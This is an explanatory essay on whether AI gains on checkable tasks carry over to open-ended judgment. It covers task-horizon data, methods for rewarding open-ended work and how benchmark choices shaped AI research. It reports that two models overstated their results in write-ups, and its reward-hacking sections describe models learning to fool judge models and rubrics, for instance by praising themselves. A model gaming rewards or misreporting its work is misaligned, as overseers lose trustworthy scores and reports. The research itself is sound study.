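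There is also far less data on judgment. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR added a few of its own tests, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Matt Putz, who works on METR's evaluations, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### OpenAI's research agents

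OpenAI has data on real work that comes with a unit of time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents finish the tasks its researchers give them without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results, grouped by how long a person would probably need:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
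|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

October's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than March's agents had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could handle at March's success rate more than doubled in seven months. If METR's formula holds for this work, and the typical task in each group was near the middle of its range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about two and a quarter hours. That is a doubling time of about five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the calculation uses only four estimated percentages, so the difference may not be meaningful.

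The level is very different, though. A horizon of two and a quarter hours is about an eighteenth of a 40-hour working week. At the pace METR measured, models would need about 15 months to lengthen their horizon eighteenfold.

The results are also much less favourable at higher reliability. By the same calculation, the agents' 80% horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. These figures are extrapolated well beyond the data, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives numbers that imply a similar horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI. Naam, a technology writer, calculates that popular projections based on METR's measure overestimate the 80% horizon by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be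 able to mark them, and so leave out the messiness of real work.

Naam compares real work with projections from other benchmark scores, not with horizons that METR measured directly. His critics also point out that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks required asking a colleague for something, an agent working alone would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and a skilled person might not manage that either. A fair comparison would need the success rate of people working alone on the same tasks.

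The choice of tasks could distort the trend in either direction. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which jobs suit an agent and assign it more of those, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Some checkable work is evidently still very hard for the agents, so their results by type of task don't fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second kind of task as complex coding. Much of this coding should be easy to score, since a program can measure whether the code gives the right output and how fast it runs.

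Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures show that being able to do such a task is very different from doing it reliably. OpenAI also said people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

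### Inventing a method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can make a discovery that a researcher would be proud of. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let each spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence that they could have invented it.

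This is a high standard. People noticed the human method because it worked, and most researchers trying to improve training in the same way would probably have found nothing as good. The result is strong evidence that these two models couldn't match a recent success by experts, but weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical researcher.

Anthropic had reported a much better result in April. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the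 problem and decided how to score it. The winning method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Both projects left the method open and gave the result a numerical score. The agents in Anthropic's project could therefore try an idea, see the score and try again, much as AlphaEvolve does. Epoch AI's models could also run experiments, so a numerical score was evidently not enough by itself. The two problems may have differed in how many good solutions they had.

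The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in July had no such score. They did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who knew those questions best rejected both of the agents' papers. METR saw a similar pattern with Mythos 5, which handled difficult software well but chose poor measures of success. In both cases the models were better at carrying out work than at deciding which work was worth doing.

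### Why do models do worse on open-ended work?

If models lag on open-ended work, the reason may be that skill from checkable tasks carries over only weakly to judgment. But open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and messier, and people may grade them more strictly than a program would, so these differences could also produce a gap. If length is the obstacle, the gap should close as models become able to handle longer tasks. If people are stricter than programs, models may be worse at "verifiable" work than their scores suggest. Weak transfer would be the most serious problem for the labs, because more practice on math and code wouldn't help much.

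Length can't be the whole explanation. Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a different platform, all jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were far better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. All these jobs had very clear specifications. OpenAI's agents, in contrast, did worse than task length alone would predict. They completed 46% of tasks of about three hours, while a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete between 85% and 93%, depending on β.

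Models seem to do worse on messy tasks even when a program does the marking. METR's original study rated its tasks for features such as unclear instructions and changing conditions. No model scored above 30% on the messier half of the longer tasks, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* recounts. All the tasks were scored automatically, so strict human graders can't explain that result. The study also found that scores on the messier and cleaner tasks had risen at similar rates, which is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's claim. But it dates from early 2025, before laboratories had done most of their reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, so the rates may have diverged since.

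Strict grading is probably responsible for part of the gap too. METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and they rejected about half, for reasons such as poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 90% on the tests would score only 45% with the maintainers. If maintainers kept rejecting half of all passing repairs, the success rate could never rise above 50%, which is the kind of low ceiling that Ord describes. But their higher standard isn't necessarily unfair, because code that nobody wants to merge is worse code, even if it passes the tests.

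The philosophical arguments are the best evidence of a weakness in judgment itself. Rating an argument takes little time and doesn't require an agent to find its way around a messy computer system, so neither difficulty explains the poor results. People did better on the same task, so harsher treatment of AI isn't an obvious explanation either. METR (2026) uses a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its tests of this kind. The ratings come from people, however, so a model could also lose points for disagreeing with a group that shares certain tastes, whereas in mathematics it could prove the experts wrong.

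Epoch AI's test rules out strict grading as an explanation, because each method was judged by a numerical score, but it doesn't separate weak transfer from the length and messiness of the task. Rejections by expert reviewers, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, could reflect all three. To separate them, researchers could ask people and models for the same kind of work, such as a plan for an evaluation, give both the same time and information, and have graders mark the results without knowing who wrote them. They could then compare the gap between people and models with the gap on an equally long and messy task that a program can score.

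If models are clearly weaker at judgment, laboratories may just have trained them less for it, so the weakness wouldn't prove that judgment is hard to learn. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress since the arrival of reasoning models on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, which laboratories had deliberately targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems that a program can also score but that laboratories hadn't focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Still, the result suggests that progress depends on which tasks laboratories choose to train for, not only on whether a program can score them.

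### How much research depends on judgment

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research without developing good judgment. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic thinks that Claude already excels at this kind of work and that choosing a direction is a single-digit percentage of research. If it were 5% and everything else took no time, research would go 20 times as fast. Anthropic also suspects that models' judgment will eventually improve, just as their ability to explain jokes did, though people once thought models couldn't learn to do that.

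According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks, so it mainly measures progress on tasks with clear scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning closely.

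Kapoor and his colleagues expect the slowest part of research to limit such gains, and Anthropic accepts the principle. Its staff now produce code faster than people can review it and come up with more ideas than the company can pursue. The two sides disagree about how large the slow part is. A doubling of overall speed doesn't settle the question, because AI could have made half of the work almost instant or made nearly all of it take half as long.

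## Can reliable scoring be built for open-ended work?

If practice on mathematics and code doesn't improve a model's judgment enough, laboratories can try to make more kinds of work checkable. The case for this starts from what Wei calls the verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei ties ease of training to five properties of a task, including how quickly solutions can be checked and whether people agree on what a good solution is. He reasons that a neural network learns most when the trainer can correct it many times, with plenty of information each time about what worked.

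Wei words the law as a proportion but gives no unit of verifiability, so it is a rule of thumb. It is useful in practice because people can change how verifiable a task is. Will Brown, head of applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, says in his 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* that most real tasks, such as writing a report or handling a refund, have no exact check. One of his remedies is to work backwards from a solution. A model reads a document and writes a question that the document answers. The trainer then hides the document, and the model in training has to find the answer by searching. Programmers can do something similar by deleting files from a working program and using its existing tests to check whether a model has restored them.

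These checks are reliable because somebody has already worked out the solution. Researchers have tried four other ways to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code. Each either requires less of the solution in advance or makes better use of what already exists.

### A judge model with a reference answer

A judge model can mark answers more easily if it sees the right answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 638,000 Chinese university exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics, and removed the multiple-choice options so that a model had to answer in its own words. They estimated that only 45.4% of questions across subjects had a single-term answer that a fixed rule could check.

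Their judge receives the question, the last line of the model's answer and an expert's reference answer. It outputs 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The trainer can also use the probability the judge assigns to a match as the reward, so the reward can fall between 0 and 1. For example, if the judge outputs 0 with a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.1.

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 of the questions and tested it on 6,000 others:

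| Training | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 23.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed rule | 24.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge model | 31.2% |

In another experiment, more data widened the difference. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 questions raised accuracy from 30.8% to 35.0% with a judge but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule.

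However, the larger model used to train the judge also graded the final test, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model accepts. GPT-4o's grades closely matched the larger model's, which is some reassurance, but the two models could share a weakness. The method also needs a reference answer that settles the question, such as the answer to an exam question about contract law. A request to draft a contract has many good answers, and a judge that looks for a match with the reference would reject most of them.

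### The model's own probability of the right answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, did without a judge. In their method, VeriFree, the model writes out its reasoning, and the trainer then puts the reference answer in place of the model's own. The reward is the probability that the model would have given the reference answer at that point:

$$\text{reward} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

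Here *x* is the question, *z* the reasoning, *y*\* the reference answer and π_θ the model's probability. Suppose a piece of reasoning leads the model to the right answer 30% of the time. A verifier would give a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't vary with which answer the model happens to produce after that reasoning, so the model gets a steadier signal.

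VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a separate judge model raised it to 65.9%. VeriFree also improved scores outside science, from 31.4% to 37.3% in law and from 47.2% to 54.6% in history.

The equivalence with a verifier holds only if the right answer can be written in exactly one way. A model that gives "1.6" a high probability gets little reward when the reference is "8/5". Longer answers make this worse, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and one unlikely token can make that product very small. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained only on questions with answers shorter than seven tokens.

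Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the product with an average. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, but the average moves only from 0.54 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues also subtract *r*′, the average when the model answers without reasoning, so that it earns nothing for answers it could have guessed:

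$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{reward} = \max(0,\ r - r')$$

Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four tests of general subjects rose from 44.9 to 56.1 with the new reward. The average rose to 54.7 with a rule-based verifier, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new reward. VeriFree scored 52.6 when Yu and colleagues ran it themselves.

Neither method obviously applies to a policy memo. Even with a good memo as the reference, the reward would measure how well the reasoning predicts that memo's wording, so a better memo with a different argument would get no extra reward.

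### Rubrics

A rubric, a written list of criteria, lets different answers earn the same score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, working from reference answers. A judge model then checks each answer against the criteria. One way to combine the results is a weighted average:

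$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Each *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weights *w* are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Suppose a question about chest pain is graded on four weighted criteria: telling the patient to call an ambulance (essential), listing other warning signs (important), explaining the cause (optional) and avoiding false claims (pitfall). An answer that meets the first three but includes a false claim scores 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69. A short, accurate answer that only tells the patient to call an ambulance scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66, so training would favour the answer with the false claim. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights like these brittle and got better results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score.

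They tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.9% after training with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10, and 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers. The physicians' own rubrics did about as well, at 34.8%. Model-written rubrics reached only 32.0% without reference answers, so part of the gain depended on an expert having answered the question first. The same small judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, both supplied the training rewards and graded the test.

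### Translation into a formal language

A language model translated problems into Lean's formal language, and AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean could check. Other researchers want to use formal checks for arguments in ordinary language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model translates each candidate solution into a formal language, a checker tests it against the formal version of the problem, and solutions that fail are discarded. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) applies reinforcement learning from formal verification to logical reasoning in ordinary language.

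*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes the same for law. A language model would translate statutes, regulations and precedents into a formal language, and the checker's results would become the reward. This could work well for the parts of law that resemble calculation, such as determining whether stated facts trigger a tax.

The weak point is the translation into formal language. According to *ReForm* (2025), models that translate mathematics this way often write valid statements that differ in meaning from the original. AlphaProof could learn from mistranslated problems, but a lawyer needs the statute the legislature passed, and a checker would approve a flawless argument based on a mistranslated statute. Translation also cannot make a vague term precise. If a driver is liable for failing to take reasonable care, a checker can confirm that liability follows from carelessness, but someone still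 has to decide whether the driver was careless.

### What a faulty judge teaches

A judge model can be right most of the time and still approve mostly bad work. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to a hard question and 10% are good. The judge accepts 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones:

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 90 | 180 | 270 |
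| Rejected | 10 | 720 | 730 |

The judge is right about 810 of the 1,000 answers, but only a third of the answers it accepts are good. By Rad and colleagues' rule, training would still help if the judge's mistakes were random, because the judge accepts a larger share of the good answers than of the bad ones.

But a judge's mistakes usually follow a pattern. Suppose it always accepts confidently worded bad answers, and these are the 180 bad answers it accepts. The mean reward is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.444, so GRPO gives good answers an average weight of (0.9 − 0.27)/0.444 = +1.42 and confident bad answers a weight of (1 − 0.27)/0.444 = +1.64. Training therefore reinforces each confident bad answer more strongly than the average good one. If this continues long enough, the judge may accept every answer even though none is good. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means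 raising the score without doing the task better.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) produced almost exactly this outcome with school arithmetic problems. A small Qwen model answered them in a format that left little room for reasoning, judged its own answers without a key, and was then trained to prefer the ones it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%.

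Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. A panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The wrong answers that passed after training looked right and were shorter on average than before, so the model had not learned a crude trick such as padding its answers.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's did help. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. It is a good remedy where the judge can solve the problem and compare two short answers, but two good policy memos needn't match. Zhou also shows that the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When the model was free to reason and began with 84% accuracy, the gap was less than nine percentage points. The danger is therefore greatest on work that models still do badly,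 where labs most need a new source of training.

### Reward hacking with rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics prevent this. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Gunjal co-wrote both papers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, again GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

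With the weak judge, the model increasingly got credit it hadn't earned. Early in the medical training, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end it rejected 65%. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With the stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

Training with the weak judge still produced some real improvement. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% and then lost a quarter of its gain as training continued. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended, at 31.6%. So the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported are probably at least partly real, but the rewards from GPT-4o-mini would not have shown when to stop training.

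A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could mislead, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, with less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out.

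The panel consists of language models too, and nobody asked physicians which answers were better. Models may dislike long answers more than patients do. But the drop in factual accuracy would make the answers worse for any reader.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave their judge a known flaw by adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as praising one's own answer. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to do so sooner if the feature already appeared in good answers. A model trained on medical questions without any bonus improved from 42.8% to 47.4% on HealthBench, while one that learned to praise itself ended below its starting score, at 36.1%.

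A second judge may not detect the damage. In the instruction-following experiments, the model that praised itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a judge model, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

### Are judge models getting better?

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 decisions from 21 judge models that had to choose the better of two answers. Earlier research had found that judges favour long answers, but in all 21 models the link between length and verdict was close to zero. The models differed widely in how much they favoured answers in a particular position. The worst, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons, when an unbiased judge would split them evenly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly balanced. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts each time it repeated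 the test, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is unbiased.

Users can cancel a position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. A bias that all judges share is harder to find, and averaging over more judges can't remove it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judge models' ratings of another model's behaviour matched that model's self-description in a way that human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

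Researchers are also making rubrics harder to exploit, though their methods only partly solve the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at every training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same ones each time. Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and improved scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on a difficult version of HealthBench and 7% on a set of research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a model's attempts to cheat and repairs the rubric before training begins.

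The results with stronger judges are encouraging for AI labs, whose current models are far better than GPT-4o-mini. But in Mahmoud's experiments the stronger judge was also much larger than the model it graded. A lab training its best model has no better model to use as a judge. It can instead give the judge advantages such as a reference answer, more time or access to the facts, but these help most on questions that facts can settle.

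### Costly, slow and disputed checks

Open-ended work can be hard to score for different reasons. Checking an essay full of factual claims takes a lot of work. A new diet, such as Wei's example of eating only bison and broccoli, takes a moment to suggest but years to test. Experts may also disagree about what makes a policy memo good.

The four methods mainly reduce the work experts must do. An expert writes a reference answer or a rubric once, and a computer can then score any number of attempts. Formal translation is similar, since the hard part for people is confirming that the translation is right.

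None of the methods can shorten the time it takes to learn whether a diet works. A judge model can rate how healthy a diet seems, but training on that rating rewards diets that look plausible, whether or not they work. Finished trials could supply reference answers, but only for diets already tested. Hindsight helps when results arrive within hours. Will Brown points out that a judge finds an agent's mistakes more easily once it can see what happened next, and Anthropic gave its Claude judge this advantage in a test of research judgment.

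Disagreement among experts is a different problem, because there may be no right verdict for a judge to learn. Norman and colleagues measured how well judge models agree with human labels, using a statistic called kappa that removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. If they agree on 75% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The best model reached 0.875 on a benchmark where one answer was objectively correct, but no model exceeded 0.511 on MT-Bench, where people had marked which answer they preferred. Better models may close some of that gap, but part of it probably reflects disagreement among the people, which no judge can remove.

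Scoring with a rubric avoids such disagreement by applying the rubric writer's standard. This is fine for a company that wants every report in its house style. But when a government memo is scored this way, whoever wrote the rubric has already decided what good policy advice is, and people who would have written a different rubric won't accept a higher score as evidence of better advice.

Assessing a choice of research direction takes a lot of work, it can be a long time before the results show whether the choice was good, and people often disagree about it. A rubric could check that a proposal states a testable hypothesis and covers the earlier work. A model would probably learn to meet those criteria quickly, but many proposals that meet them aren't worth pursuing.

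## How the choice of easily scored problems shaped the field

Researchers who can't score open-ended work can choose a problem that already has a score. AI researchers have done this since the 1950s, when several of the field's founders took up chess. In the 1980s the American government began to fund work on such problems. These choices affected which methods researchers developed and what they counted as progress.

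### Chess and the fruit fly

Geneticists learned much about heredity from the fruit fly, *Drosophila*, which is cheap to keep and breeds quickly. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI to justify the expensive computer time he spent on it. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, points out that the fly also changed genetics. Research on how traits pass between generations flourished, while researchers neglected embryology. He argues that chess had a similar effect on AI.

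Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, liked the game for its sharply defined moves and clear goal. Chess also had prestige. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1973 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". His remark is direct evidence that he expected a win at one scored problem to reveal something about intelligence in general.

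Shannon described two kinds of chess program. One would examine all plausible moves to a limited depth, and the other would follow only the most promising lines, as strong human players do. He preferred the second and expected the first to be slow and weak. But the first suited computers well. It relied on minimax, a procedure based on the assumption that each player will choose their best move. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black's two replies lead to positions worth +3 and −2 to White, and after B, to positions worth +1 and 0. Black would answer A with the reply worth −2 and B with the one worth 0, so White should play B. The program needs very little knowledge of chess beyond a formula for valuing positions, which might give one point for a pawn and nine for a queen.

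Minimax programs were easy to write and improved whenever computers got faster, and annual tournaments made the improvement visible. After a minimax program won the first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the approach Shannon had preferred. Ensmenger concludes that the winning technique produced little theory and distracted researchers from more widely useful ideas. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, made the same complaint. Battles (2010), in *Chess Match (11)*, quotes him as saying it was as if geneticists had "organized fruit fly races" and put their effort into breeding flies that could win.

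Ensmenger suggests that a different game, particularly Go, might have led the field in a different direction. This is plausible because AlphaGo had to learn how to value positions. But the computers of the 1970s were far too slow for that kind of learning, so an early focus on Go might only have produced weak Go programs. Ensmenger also reached his verdict roughly five years before AlphaGo showed how much search could achieve when combined with learning. Chess did leave the field with one influential idea, since it is the first example in Sutton's "Bitter Lesson".

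### The common task method

Chess researchers had picked their own problem, but in speech recognition the funder, the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, picked it. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) tells this history using 45 interviews, archives and counts of published papers. From the 1960s DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history DARPA commissioned, they looked for clues in the presenters' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". The researchers couldn't settle their disagreements either, because they had no shared idea of what a good theory of intelligence should achieve.

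John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition research in 1969. He compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and accused its promoters of using glamour and deceit. American funding for such work largely dried up until the mid-1980s, when DARPA answered his criticism by insisting on evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, with restarting funding this way, and believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

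Under the common task method, every team receives the same training examples. A referee keeps other examples hidden, runs each team's program on them and reports the scores. In speech recognition, the score was the share of words that a program transcribed correctly. Wayne held the first contest in 1987, between two programs. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, followed hand-written rules. The other, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that works out which words most probably produced a series of sounds. BBN's program won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled whether they were right.

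A research community has obvious reasons to adopt this method. A funder who can't follow the theory can still compare two numbers. Newcomers can compete without a famous supervisor or the money to collect their own data. The method also ends disputes, because rivals agree in advance on how to decide the winner. A talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes the method as originally a guard against fraud and suggests that its most important effects may have been to lower barriers to entry and speed up communication. In its summary of a lecture by the linguist Mark Liberman on the method's history, the Simons Foundation notes that shared data and scores make it possible to compare a scientific hypothesis with a piece of engineering.

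Some researchers objected to being tested twice a year. Liberman told Koch and Peterson that a colleague had found the tests "like being in first grade again". But the researchers who had objected were soon testing their own programs every hour.

The statistician David Donoho explains the later spread of the method in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). When researchers share their data and code and compete on a public challenge, anyone can take the best program so far, change it and measure the result. He says this leads to "much higher performance on the task metric". But the metric may not be what the sponsor needs. In 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars for a better way to predict how its customers would rate films, but never put the winning program into service.

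### How accuracy crowded out other aims

Koch and Peterson argue that scored contests first broadened the field and later narrowed it. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were about equally accurate, so researchers also cared how simple the methods were, how easily people could understand their decisions and how much data they needed. Many papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Tables giving only final accuracy later replaced most of these curves. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, and such tables omit much of the information needed to measure this efficiency.

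In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify objects in photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of its closest rival. Its design was much like that of a network from 1989, but it was far larger and ran on graphics chips. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for keywords and found that work on deep learning grew very rapidly from 2013, while work on the other families of methods stayed level and so became a smaller share of a growing field. They call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", a research community that pursues one approach and judges it by one standard.

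Part of their explanation is about careers. If a paper needs a record score to get into a good venue, the safest project is a small improvement to the method that holds the current record. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, while nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. Chollet, whom they also interviewed, expected the field to look for new directions only once it had "run out of steam" with the current one.

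The interviews are direct evidence of how some researchers saw their choices. The claim that scoring drove out better ideas is an inference and much less certain, since the other methods may have faded because they were worse. Koch and Peterson give additional causes, including faster chips, larger datasets and the wealth of companies such as Google and Facebook. To show that the field lost something valuable, someone would have to find out what a neglected method could have done with similar resources.

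Koch and Peterson also concede, in the laboratories' favor, that AI made its most dramatic progress after its researchers gave up much of their freedom to choose problems, and partly for that reason. They regard this as a serious challenge to the belief that science needs undirected research.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Bernard Koch had earlier measured this narrowing in the datasets that researchers use. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 26,691 papers in 133 research areas, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis. They used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. If researchers use dataset *i* a total of *x*ᵢ times, there are *n* datasets and the average use is *x̄*, then

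$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \times \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The result is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose an area has four datasets, which researchers use 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. Three pairs of datasets differ by 60, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 360. The average use is 25, so the second fraction is 360/(2 × 16 × 25) = 0.45. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.60, which is also the median Koch and colleagues found for 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each area, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

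Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Researchers also borrowed heavily from datasets made for other areas. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their programs on datasets made for that purpose.

Later studies found similar habits. *DataFinder* (2023) found that more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular in their field. *AgentExpt* (2025), which covers 108,825 papers, reports that the reuse rate for baselines, the established methods researchers compare their own against, has stayed above 70% in recent years.

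Some concentration is healthy, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers need shared data to compare their results. Language research was a partial exception, since its researchers created new datasets more often and the rise in concentration there was weaker and depended on the statistical model. Today's general systems grew mainly out of language research, so concentration on a few datasets can't fully explain how the field developed. The counts also cover only which datasets researchers used, so any effect on their beliefs about intelligence is an inference.

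### Benchmarks for "general" abilities

The common task method began with specific jobs such as transcribing speech. Researchers later presented benchmarks as measures of abilities as broad as "language understanding". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, including one only for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

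The creators of GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, collected 30 task proposals from colleagues, then rejected many for practical reasons such as licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. All the remaining tasks involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. ImageNet also had gaps in its coverage. About 45% of its images in 2011 came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India.

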